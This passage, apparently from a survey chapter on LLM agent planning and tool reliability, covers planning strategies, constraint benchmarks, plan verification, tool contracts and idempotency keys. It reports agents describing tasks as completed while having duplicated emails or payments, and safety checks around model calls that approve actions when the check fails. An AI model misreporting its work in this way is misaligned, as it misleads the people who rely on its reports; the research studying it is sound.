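Replanning after call k fails: new plan = π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

Planning first makes most sense when the steps are known and mistakes are serious. Because the whole plan exists before any call runs, a person or a program can check it, and calls that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. It also takes less compute, because the model plans once instead of rereading a growing history before every call. The invoicing job suits this approach because the steps are the same for every customer and a sent email can't be taken back. However, one wrong assumption early on can invalidate the rest of the plan.

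Step-by-step planning is better when each result determines what to do next. An agent looking for the cause of a fall in sales can't choose its fifth query until it has seen the results of the first four. Besides the cost, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two drawbacks of this method: the agent doesn't look ahead, and it can get stuck repeating itself.

The argument for replanning on failure follows from the formulas. When a call fails, the replanning agent has the same record of actions and results that a step-by-step agent would have at that point. The two differ only in how often they consult it. Otani and colleagues compared the two approaches using four models on about 3,000 questions that required lookups in databases of facts or in Wikipedia. They found no statistical evidence that step-by-step planning was more accurate, even for questions with long chains of lookups,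 many parallel branches or tools with strict input requirements. Planning first and replanning on failure used a third to a half as many tokens. Caching should narrow the difference in cost.

A failed lookup does no harm, however, so these questions are a favourable case. If an agent sends two emails and replans when the third fails, it cannot take back the first two. Replanning also depends on detecting the failure. In Otani and colleagues' database tests, a call failed if it returned no valid result, so a plausible wrong answer would not trigger a new plan. A step-by-step agent has a chance to notice the error. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and accept that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory or fast-changing ones.

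Mao and colleagues' results seem to contradict theirs. In a simulated set of everyday applications, Plan-and-Solve, which writes a complete plan in ordinary language and then carries it out, completed 29.3% of tasks, while ReAct, the standard step-by-step method, completed 51.3%. But Mao and colleagues note that Plan-and-Solve can do little to revise its plan when something goes wrong, and Otani and colleagues suspect that planning first has a poor reputation because of tests like this. The tasks also differed, because actions in the applications change things that later actions depend on. Nobody has yet separated these two explanations on the same tasks.

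A common compromise, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes, is to plan the main stages in advance and work step by step within each one. This works only if the agent sticks to the stages. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) notes that when a planner hands its plan to a general-purpose step-by-step agent, nothing forces that agent to follow it.

### Decomposition guided by tools

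TaReD, which Mao and colleagues published in October 2026, lets the agent see what its tools can do while it splits the task, to try to prevent subtasks that no tool can perform. This is difficult when there are many tools. The experiment used AppWorld, a set of nine simulated applications with 457 tools. Putting every tool's description in the prompt takes up space and distracts the model, while choosing a few likely tools in advance may leave out one that the task needs.

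TaReD arranges the tools in a tree instead. The branches are 137 categories with short summaries of what the tools below them do, and the leaves are the tools themselves, each with its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. Codex drew up the categories from the tools' documentation, and an ordinary program built and checked the tree. For each task, the agent then follows a recursive procedure:

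1. It reads summaries from the top of the tree downwards until it knows enough to plan the task. If the expected branch lacks something, it searches other branches, and if the tools can't do the task, it stops.
2. It judges whether a short series of tool calls would complete the task.
3. If so, it plans the calls, reads the full description of each tool just before using it, fills in the inputs and stores the result under a reference.
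4. If not, it splits the task into ordered subtasks, records which of them need results from others, and applies the whole procedure to each in turn.
5. If a subtask fails or its outcome is uncertain, the agent returns to the task above it and revises the split or gives up.

In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, a user wants the agent to find a project deadline in an email and add it to Todoist, a to-do list app. The agent finds the email branch of the tree and splits the task into reading the message and creating the to-do item. It reads the message, stores the contents and extracts the deadline. It looks up the exact inputs of the Todoist tool only after this, and passes on the deadline without copying the whole email into the prompt.

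Mao and colleagues tested TaReD on the hardest AppWorld tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna for every method. They compared it with Plan-and-Solve, ReAct and ADaPT, which tries to carry out a task directly and splits it only if that fails. They also ran TaReD's recursive procedure with other ways of finding tools. The last column shows the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant of a task.

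| Method | Tools the model could see | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | Subset chosen in advance | 29.3% | 16% |
| ADaPT | Subset chosen in advance | 46.7% | 22% |
| ReAct | Subset chosen in advance | 51.3% | 26% |
| TaReD's procedure | Subset chosen in advance | 51.3% | 32% |
| TaReD's procedure | Short descriptions of all 457 | 52.0% | 22% |
| TaReD's procedure | Subset that the agent could extend | 58.7% | 42% |
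| TaReD | Tree | 69.3% | 48% |

The largest gain Mao and colleagues report is 40 percentage points over Plan-and-Solve, the weakest method. The gain over ReAct is 18 points. When recursive splitting used the same preselected tools as ReAct, it completed the same number of tasks, so its advantage came from better access to tools. In 12% of tasks, there was strong evidence that a tool missing from the preselected subset had made success impossible. These tasks made up about a quarter of the failures.

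The tree also kept the prompt short. On average, the agent saw summaries of about 34 of the 457 tools and read the full descriptions of about 11, but it had to make extra model calls to explore the tree. The experiment covers one model and one simulated environment. A tree built from inaccurate documentation would mislead the agent.

### Loops and merging branches

The workflows so far have had no loops, but real work often returns to an earlier step. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-Based Agents* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to improve a video interview. The system transcribes the interview, summarises the text, picks out topics, produces a new voiceover, removes noise and synchronises the sound with the picture. If the synchronisation is poor, it goes back to the transcript. The step that picks out topics needs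 the summary and the original transcript, so two branches merge there.

An ordinary graph can represent all of this, but only as a collection of separate arrows. Zhao and colleagues' system, TopoPlanner, adds the loops and merges as objects in their own right. It first ignores the direction of the arrows and chooses a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the tools without forming a closed path. Each remaining link then closes exactly one path. A connected graph with V tools and E links therefore has

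E − V + 1

independent closed paths. The video workflow has six tools and seven links, which gives two. One is the triangle of transcript, summary and topics, and the other is the route back from synchronisation. TopoPlanner treats each closed path as a region, called a 2-cell, while the tools are 0-cells and the links are 1-cells. Together they form a cellular complex, a term from topology. The triangle counts as a region even though no step in it repeats.

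When a request arrives, the system selects the parts of the complex that seem relevant. If it selects a region, it must also keep every tool and link on the region's boundary, so that no loop loses a step. It then compresses the selection into a vector and inserts the vector into a language model's prompt. The model writes the names of the tools in order.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues added generated tasks with loops and merges to four existing collections of tool-planning tasks. On the multimedia tasks, with the small model Vicuna-7B, TopoPlanner got 54.8% of plans completely right, compared with 7.1% for GTool, which gives the model an ordinary graph. Without the regions, TopoPlanner's score fell to 34.2%, so the regions account for a large part of the gain.

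Vicuna-7B dates from 2023, and stronger models need less help. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, got 47.8% of the multimedia plans right without a graph and 61.2% with a version of TopoPlanner that selects among the model's proposals. The method also depends on an accurate graph of which tools feed into which. When Zhao and colleagues removed half the links from the graph for one set of tasks, the system still chose the tools almost as well, but its score for connecting them correctly fell from 59.6 to 31.6 out of 100.

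These scores measure how closely a plan matches a reference plan. The system doesn't choose inputs, and Zhao and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify that a plan will run. A loop needs a stopping condition, which they leave to the program that runs the plan. In the classical model, a loop that runs at most three times becomes three copies of the same steps, each with its own preconditions, and the usual check applies to all of them.

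### Planning under constraints

So far a plan has had to produce the right result from the tools available. In practice there are often further conditions, such as a limit on the number of calls. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, a benchmark from March 2026, tested how well models work under many such constraints at once. They used 12 types in four groups:

- Resource constraints limit the rounds of interaction, the total number of tool calls and the number of calls to particular tools.
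- Behaviour constraints require some tools to run before others, require some to run together, or set how many may run at once.
- Toolset constraints cover which tools and parameters exist, which parameters are compulsory and what type of value each one takes.
- Response constraints govern the length, format and content of the final answer.

The benchmark has 200 tasks, averaging about nine tools and seven types of constraint each. Ye and colleagues started from existing tasks without explicit constraints and had a model produce a correct solution to each one. They then added constraints consistent with that solution, so the task remained possible. Graduate students checked the tasks and the code that detects violations. During a run, this code checks every step, and when it finds a violation, the model receives a description of the problem and a request for a correction.

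Nine models took the test, each with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the results with reasoning, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Solved with no violation | Solved, counting corrected violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% |
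| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% |

A model can score this low even if it meets most constraints. A model that met each of seven independent constraints 80% of the time would meet all seven only 21% of the time, and it would still have to solve the task. But every model violated at least one constraint in more than half of its runs.

The most common violations were exceeding the limit on total tool calls and leaving required content out of the final answer. Ye and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for eventually succeeding through trial and error, which teaches them to disregard limits on calls. They attribute the missing content to the models' habit of summarising what the tools return. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help. It made GPT-5.1 better at respecting limits on particular tools but worse at respecting the overall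 limit, possibly because the model explored more.

GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected a larger share of its own, about 65% after feedback, compared with about 19% for OpenAI o3. Correction is useful when the validator can reject a bad call before it runs, as it could in many of these cases, but it can't restore a call that the agent has already used up.

All nine models are now several generations old, and their successors appear to have no published CCTU scores. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), from August, still cited the result that no model exceeds 20%. Other tests suggest that the difficulty persists in models newer than at least some of the nine. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes a calendar task in which a model produced valid-looking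 files that double-booked people or used unavailable times. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a November benchmark of instructions with several constraints but no emphasis on tools, all 14 models solved fewer than 36% of the tasks. These results don't show how today's best models would do on CCTU.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A program can catch some of these mistakes before the agent calls any tool. OSDAG, a system for teams of robots, has a particularly simple check. As Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *OSDAG*, describe it, a language model turns an instruction into a list of m tasks. Each task Tᵢ names a robot μᵢ, an action aᵢ, an object oᵢ and a set Dᵢ of tasks that have to finish first. The system accepts a task only if

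(oᵢ ∈ S(μᵢ)) ∧ (aᵢ ∈ A(μᵢ)) ∧ (Dᵢ ⊆ {1, …, m})

Here S(μᵢ) is the set of objects within the robot's reach and A(μᵢ) is the set of actions it can perform. The last condition requires every prerequisite to be a task on the list. The system then tries to sort the tasks so that each comes after its prerequisites, which is impossible if tasks depend on each other in a circle. If a plan fails either check, the model has to write a new one.

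Once a plan passes, a scheduler starts each task as soon as its robot is free and its prerequisites are complete. In a simulated task where robots handed cubes to each other, they finished in 26.0 seconds this way, compared with 41.6 seconds when each robot had to follow a fixed order. When Canh and colleagues removed the prerequisites from the plans, every trial failed because robots reached for the same object or acted too early.

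The acceptance rule checks that the prerequisites named in a plan exist, but not that the plan includes every prerequisite it needs. In one of the test tasks, robots had to open a drawer before putting things into it. A plan that omitted this step would pass, because the objects are within reach, the robots can place things, and every named prerequisite is on the list. OSDAG succeeded in eight of ten trials of this task. A simpler method that listed all the actions in a single sequence succeeded in nine but took almost twice as long. Ten trials are too few to rank the two methods.

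Catching a missing step requires knowing the preconditions of the steps that follow it. *Prefix Executability* (2026) uses a fuller checklist to verify that each tool exists and has suitable inputs, each value is available before a step uses it, the plan collects information in time, it meets stated preconditions, and its changes are compatible with one another. This would catch the closed drawer if someone had specified that the drawer must be open before an object is placed in it.

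Some plans branch on results that nobody knows in advance. *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) checks these plans by reasoning about every possible result. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, cancels if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise refuses. The two branches cover every possible number of hours, so the plan can't get stuck. But the airline also requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, and the plan can cancel without doing this. Before the agent accesses the reservation, the verifier rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. A plan made in advance can therefore respond to results, as long as it contains a branch for each kind of result.

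On 207 tasks, Soteria's agents never broke the written rules, while the best alternative followed them in 93% of cases. Soteria's task completion rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher, depending on the model and benchmark. Soteria also blocks forbidden calls during a run, so the perfect record isn't due to the advance check alone.

Vieira da Silva and colleagues use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for planning. The solver takes a set of logical and numerical constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or returns a group of constraints that conflict. In their system for a modular production line, a database describes what each machine can do and within what limits. Language agents work out what the user wants and explain the solver's answer, but only the solver determines whether a plan satisfies the constraints. If no plan is possible, an agent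 proposes a change to the database, the user approves or rejects it, and the solver runs again.

In a test with 23 cases, the system handled all four requests that had a valid plan and fully explained three of the four that were impossible. It found a workable plan in all five cases designed to need a database change, and fully answered nine of ten questions about the machines. The test was small and covered one production line, and the agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the results are better evidence about the design than about what current models could do with it.

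Only one impossible request went wrong. The user wanted a part moved to another station and drilled, but the drilling depth of 2 mm was outside the machine's range of 5 to 10 mm, and the requested station number didn't match the one in the database. In two of five repetitions, the agent proposed setting the destination to station 3, where the part already was, instead of station 7 at the other end of the conveyor. This removed the conflict, and the solver returned a valid plan that didn't move the part.

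### Errors in the description of the tools

In that case, the solver correctly solved the problem it received, but that problem was no longer the user's. Any formal check has the same limitation when someone describes the tools or the goal wrongly. In the invoicing plan, if the document generator's description requires only that a total exist, a plan that skips the converter and uses the original amount passes the check, and the customer gets an invoice in the wrong currency. The description has to specify that the total must be in the customer's currency. Likewise, Soteria's perfect record means that no run broke the rules as He and colleagues had formalised them, but a run could still have done something the airline would object to.

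This objection is correct, but it applies to every way of planning. An agent without a formal check also relies on some idea of what its tools do, usually taken from a short description in the prompt, which it may interpret differently each time. A formal description is at least the same for every plan, so correcting a mistake in it once protects all later plans. People can also review it systematically. He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, then went through the airline's policy clause by clause to find what the rules left out. The work can be modest. In *SAGE* (2026), the rules for a simulated household robot take about 250 lines of handwritten code.

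A precondition that is too loose or missing from a tool's description is harder to notice than one that is too strict. If it is too strict, the check rejects good plans, and somebody will probably complain. Otherwise, bad plans pass the check and nobody is alerted until a tool call goes wrong. Soteria partly addresses this risk by stopping a run when a tool's result contradicts its description.

Formal descriptions are least useful where nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, as on an unfamiliar website. In such cases, a model can judge each action instead. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) uses a model to estimate from screenshots the probability that an action should not run yet, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more mistakes but also more correct actions. This approach needs no handwritten rules, but it gives only a probability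 based on the screen, whereas a formal check gives a definite answer based on a description that may be wrong. Advance checks are therefore most useful for tools whose behaviour is stable and well documented, though many tools meet neither condition.

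## The constraints of each component

A constraint is a condition on how a component may be used or on what it returns. To send its 400 invoices reliably, the company needs to know seven kinds of constraint for each tool.

| Constraint | What the company needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted inputs | Which values the tool takes, and what it does with others | Whether the database takes customer names or only numbers |
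| Units and formats | What its numbers, dates and codes mean | Whether 24000 means €24,000 or €240 |
| Size and rate limits | How much one call can return, and how often calls may run | Whether one lookup can return all 400 customers |
| Side effects | What a call changes, and whether anyone can undo it | The company can delete a draft but can't recall an email |
| Behaviour on failure | What an error, a timeout or an empty result can mean | Whether an email may have gone out despite a timeout |
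| Permissions | What the tool can reach, and on whose authority | Whether the email tool can write to anyone or only to customers |
| Tested range | The conditions under which someone has checked the tool | Whether anyone has tried an invoice with 500 lines |

The list applies to agents and people too. An accountant can approve only so many invoices a day, and an agent that has worked well on short invoices may fail on long ones.

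Many agents get information about their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server supplies each tool's entry in the agent's prompt. The entry's list of inputs covers part of the first row of the table. Most of the rest depends on what the tool's developer wrote in the description.

### Three failures without a faulty tool

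Suppose the agent begins by asking the database for every customer with orders that month. The database returns at most 100 records per call and does not indicate that more exist. The agent invoices those 100 customers, confirms that each has an invoice and reports that the job is done, even though the other 300 customers have not been invoiced.

The database also stores amounts in cents. An order for €240 appears as 24000, the agent reads this as euros, and the customer gets a bill 100 times too large. Neither the currency converter nor the document generator rejects the number, because it is a valid amount.

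Finally, the email tool sends an invoice, but the confirmation gets lost and the call times out. The agent treats the timeout as a failure and sends the invoice again, so the company bills the customer twice.

In each case, the tool worked as its developers built it and would pass a test run on it alone. These failures differ from the chance errors that accumulate over a long chain of steps. At an error rate of 0.1% per call, one or two of the 400 invoices would be wrong, whereas misreading the unit makes every invoice wrong. Voting doesn't help, because every voter receives the same number or the same incomplete list.

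Many lookup tools cap their results without indicating it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Outside benchmarks, about two in five of the tools that cap their results give no sign that more records exist. One of them, which lists customers from the payment company Stripe, drops the flag that Stripe's own service returns when the list continues. A tool described in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) fetched at most 20 documents from an archive and began its reply with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 for the year 1920.

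A harness can also truncate a result after the tool returns it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports that one harness with a 6,000-character limit truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. Within the truncated results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%, apparently because the harness kept only the beginning of each result.

### The argument for precise knowledge

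These failures suggest a general argument:

1. A component is dependable only under certain conditions.
2. An agent will reliably respect a condition only if it knows the condition or something else enforces it.
3. One undetected breach can spoil the result of the whole workflow.
4. A workflow is therefore reliable only if, for every condition that matters to the job, the agent knows and respects it, something enforces it, or something detects a breach in time.

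The first premise is close to a definition. A tool may happen to work outside its conditions, but nobody has reason to rely on it there.

The second premise allows for a plan to meet a hidden condition by luck. For example, a company with 80 customers never reaches the database's limit of 100, so the limit stays hidden until the company grows. The chance of meeting every hidden condition by luck falls quickly as their number grows, just as small error rates add up over many steps. Knowing a condition isn't always enough, since the models in the CCTU benchmark often broke constraints that were in their prompts. It is therefore safer to enforce a condition than to rely on the model knowing it, where both are possible.

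The word "undetected" is important in the third premise. If the company checks the number of invoices against a separate list of customers before sending any, it will notice that 300 are missing, and the database's limit will cause only a short delay. The conclusion therefore requires some provision for each condition that matters, which can vary by condition, but it doesn't require an agent to know everything about its tools.

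### What tool descriptions leave out

Many conditions can only be stated in the tool's description. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points: the tool's purpose, when to use it, its limitations, its inputs, examples, and whether the description was long enough. An average below 3 counted as a flaw.

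By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw, and 89.8% failed to state the tool's limitations adequately. More than half didn't make the tool's purpose clear. Descriptions from companies were no better than those from volunteers. PayPal's tool for creating invoices was described as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link", which doesn't indicate the currency, the units or whether the customer receives the invoice immediately.

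*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found similar problems in a larger set of 10,831 servers. About 73% had repeated tool names, which makes it harder for an agent to choose the right tool. The paper also found 3,449 cases of inputs with the wrong meaning and 3,093 cases of missing descriptions of what a tool returns.

A low score doesn't prove that a description causes failures, so Hasan and colleagues also rewrote descriptions and tested the result. They ran the tools to find limits that the original descriptions omitted. A tool for looking up share prices, for example, returned nothing if the start and end dates were the same. With the fuller descriptions, the agents' success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they took 67% more steps and did worse in about a sixth of the comparisons. Versions that kept only some of the information often worked just as well. The models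 included GPT-4.1 and are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

How a developer states a limit seems to matter more than how long the description is. *SilentProbe* (2026) examines commercial services that agents use as tools. One job search service doesn't accept the terms "internship" or "freelance", but it responds to them with a success code and no results, so an agent could easily conclude that no such jobs exist. The study also altered inputs to six services. When the documentation gave a restriction only in prose, 33 of 48 altered calls failed silently. None of 130 did when the restriction was in a form that software could check, because the services either returned an error or converted the input to an accepted value.

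### Learning by trial

Agents might learn tools by trying them, as people often do with software, instead of relying on descriptions. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 28 simulated tools random names and no descriptions. An agent had to work out what the tools did while solving five tasks in a row. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved all five tasks in all 20 runs, so agents can learn some tools by trial.

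The models did much worse when the tools changed. In the hardest version, some tools swapped names between tasks, calls failed at random and some tasks had a step limit. The best of the 15 models completed 25% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed none. Adding a persistent memory raised the best result to 50%. An agent that knows the old names can work out a swap by following it from tool to tool, but the agents mostly tried everything again. All of these models now have successors, which may adapt better.

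Agents can also record what they learn. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent attempts tasks with badly documented tools, then a second model reads the record of those attempts and revises the tool descriptions. This system outperformed earlier methods of improving documentation by 18.6% on average.

In both experiments, a wrong call did no lasting harm and returned results the agent could learn from. The invoicing tools don't always meet these two conditions.

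| Trial | Lasting harm? | Does the agent learn of the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling a field in a database lookup | No | Yes, from the error message |
| Requesting all customers and receiving 100 | No | No, because the list looks complete |
| Emailing amounts 100 times too large | Yes | Yes, once customers complain |
| Resending an email after a timeout | Yes, if the first one arrived | Perhaps never |

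The company can make some dangerous trials harmless by sending the first invoices to its own address, using test accounts, or having the tool show what a call would do without executing it. However, the real service may have different limits from the test account the agent learned on.

### What stronger models can infer

A stronger model might notice a limit that nobody has described. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 16 tasks in which a request could refer to either of two records. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search returns one reservation but reports two matches. Of 36 earlier models, 23 acted on the visible record in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always looked up the second record and never acted without asking.

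But when the search returned one reservation and no count, these three models acted in at least 93% of runs. They had no way of knowing that a second reservation existed. If two situations look identical to an agent, it will act equally often in both, however capable it is. It can avoid the mistake only by asking the user every time, even when there is only one reservation.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found the same division with repeated actions such as emails and payments. Li injected faults into six simulated services and recorded what each service had actually done. In one type of fault, the service completed a request but its confirmation was lost. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of these cases, because they checked what had happened before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

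In another type of fault, the call timed out while the original request was still on its way. In 56% of cases, the strong models checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through. When the network delivered a request twice and reported success, the duplication rate was 74%, since the agent had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an email call times out, and the agent must get the invoice to the customer within an hour. If the first email was lost, the agent has to resend the invoice within that hour. If the email is instead delayed by more than an hour, the agent sees exactly the same thing during that hour, so it also resends the invoice and the customer gets two.

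If the agent knew the longest possible delay, it could solve the problem by waiting that long before checking. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, the agent completed 99% of tasks without duplicates by waiting two minutes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, it achieved only 84% even by waiting an hour. Better reasoning couldn't reveal the service's longest delay, so stronger models reduce the need for precise descriptions only when tools leave evidence of their limits.

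### Why the list need not be complete

No description can cover everything a tool might do. Hallinan and colleagues note that even the makers of a search engine can't predict how it will handle every query. Tools also change. *ToolContractGate* (2026) points out that an operator may approve a tool by name, and the service behind it may then acquire new permissions or side effects. It proposes tying approval to a particular version of the tool's specification.

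But an agent needs precise knowledge only of the conditions that matter to the job, and some matter far more than others. An agent that doesn't know how a search engine ranks its results may waste a few queries, but it can't safely use an email tool at all without knowing whether the tool sends messages or saves drafts. The company can start with the effects it can't undo and leave the rest for later.

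It can also detect some breaches without knowing which limit caused them. If it compares the invoice total with the month's sales in its accounts before sending anything, it will probably find the missing customers and the amounts in cents. The accounts figure must come from a different source, because a total based on the same 100 records would repeat the mistake. The comparison wouldn't reveal a duplicate email, because the total covers invoices, not messages.

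### Contracts

Software engineers have long had a way to write down such conditions. In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the notation

{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, Q is true afterwards. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer built on this idea in a method called design by contract. Whoever calls a component must make sure that its precondition P holds, and the component's author must then make sure that its postcondition Q holds. If the caller breaks the precondition, the author has no further obligation. When something goes wrong, the contract shows which side to fix.

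A contract for the customer lookup could have the precondition that the request names a valid month. Its postcondition could be that the result contains up to 100 customers, gives amounts in euro cents and includes a flag if there are more. Two components fit together if the postcondition of the first guarantees the precondition of the second:

Q₁ ⇒ P₂

If the converter's precondition requires whole euros, this condition fails, and a person or program can find the mismatch before any invoice exists.

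Contracts also show when the company can safely replace a tool. The new version must accept everything the old one accepted and guarantee at least as much (P ⇒ P′ and Q′ ⇒ Q). For example, an update that returns amounts in euros instead of cents breaks any workflow that divides by 100.

A well-known failure of this kind is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The unit that measured the rocket's motion reused software from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that, so the engineers had left the conversion unprotected to save computing capacity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit.

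Less than 40 seconds into the flight, the number became too large and the conversion failed. The routine that performed the conversion had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5. A backup unit running the same software had failed a moment earlier. The main unit then shut down and sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles sharply, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself.

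In 1997, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer argued that the routine should have carried an explicit precondition limiting the number's size, so that anyone reusing it would know to check. Ken Garlington, a software engineer, replied that a written precondition would have helped only if someone had compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory. The official inquiry had found that nobody tested the unit with that trajectory before the flight. A precondition makes a limit visible, but somebody still has to check whether a new use stays within it.

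### Enforcing contracts at run time

A program can do much of this checking while an agent works. Soteria, by He and colleagues, does this and also verifies plans in advance. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a similar procedure that runs a tool only if its precondition is true and records the result only if the postcondition holds. This keeps bad data out of later steps, but the postcondition is checked after the tool has run, which is too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

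Some conditions involve more than one call. The supervisor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) sits between the agent and its tools and can test calls, results, permissions and running counts. ToolContractGate has a mode that lets all calls through but records which ones it would have blocked, so an operator can find overly strict rules before enforcing them.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied how well existing software does this around the language model itself. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. One AI agent worked out, without seeing the code, what each call's contract should contain, and another extracted the conditions the code enforces. The researchers reviewed the agents' work and compared the two lists.

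At 82% of the places, the code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfied the whole expected contract. Many checks tested the form of the model's reply but not its meaning. Others approved an action when the check itself failed. For instance, Google's Gemini CLI has an optional safety feature that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy. Five of the feature's six code paths allow the call, including those for an empty reply and a failed request.

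The 5.3% figure overstates the security risk. Weng and colleagues ruled out 83% of the gaps as security risks, some because a later check would catch the problem and others because they only caused failed runs or poorer results, which still matter for reliability. They reproduced 38 of the remaining weaknesses in practice. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and blocked every known variant in 23.

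### Contracts for agents

An agent may respond differently to the same input on different runs, so no author can guarantee its output as Meyer's method requires. As Weng and colleagues put it, the postcondition of a model call holds only where the program checks it.

With a check in place, the program around the agent can make a weaker guarantee that it will either pass on a result that satisfies the postcondition or report a failure. If an agent gets an invoice right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the check catches every error, three attempts produce a correct invoice 99.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company knows it needs to step in.

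This guarantee is only as good as the check. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the check misses a share m of bad results, the share of accepted results that are bad is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

With p = 0.9 and m = 0.2, about 2.2% of accepted invoices are wrong. A program can check that an invoice's lines add up to its total and that the address belongs to the customer, but it can't easily check whether an email is tactful or an explanation of falling sales is correct. For work like this, the best available substitute for a contract is a measured success rate and a description of the tasks used to measure it.

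### Safe repetition, rollback and permissions

Developers can make some constraints less dangerous by changing the tool. A call is repeat-safe, or idempotent, if making it several times has the same effect as making it once. Marking an order as billed is repeat-safe. Sending an email isn't, but a service can make it so with an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to the request. The service acts on the first request with a given key and returns the original result for any repeat. The company could build the key from the month and the customer's number, so that a delayed email and its replacement carry the same key and the service sends only one.

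In Li's experiment, offering keys on every action that wasn't already repeat-safe reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of cases without special instructions. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Having a program attach the keys automatically raised the share of tasks completed without duplicates to 99%. Automatic retries without keys reduced that share from 72% to 50%. The agents' reports were little help, since agents described the task as completed in 90% of the cases in which they had duplicated something.

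Another weakness of leaving the key to the model is that the label on an irrelevant key can affect whether the model reuses the valid one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models one valid key and one irrelevant key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes.

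Rollback restores an earlier state after something has gone wrong. It works well for files and databases under the company's control, but not for effects elsewhere. The company can send a credit note after billing a customer twice, but the customer has still received two bills. It should therefore finish all the reversible work first, generating the 400 invoices as drafts and checking them before sending any. If it then sends five and waits for a response before sending the rest, a mistake that the checks missed will affect fewer customers.

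Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even when every other measure fails. Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection. Suppose the company wants invoices to go only to customers. It could put this rule in the prompt, which the agent may ignore. It could have a program check each address against the customer list, which works unless the program has a bug. Or it could provide an email tool that accepts only a customer number and looks up the address itself, so the agent cannot email anyone else. Only 25% of the constraints that Weng and colleagues judged to need this third level had it. However, a narrow tool also blocks legitimate uses that nobody foresaw.

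Zhao and colleagues tested a tool of this kind. They modified the retail tasks in τ-bench so that another customer shared the requester's name and postcode. When the original lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. They then changed the tool to require a street address and return an account only if the address matched. This made the mistake impossible as long as the customer gave the right address, and the earlier models completed about as many tasks as they had without the second customer. Anyone who knows the address can pass this check, so a real shop would also need to verify the customer's identity.

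### A simulation connected to the internet

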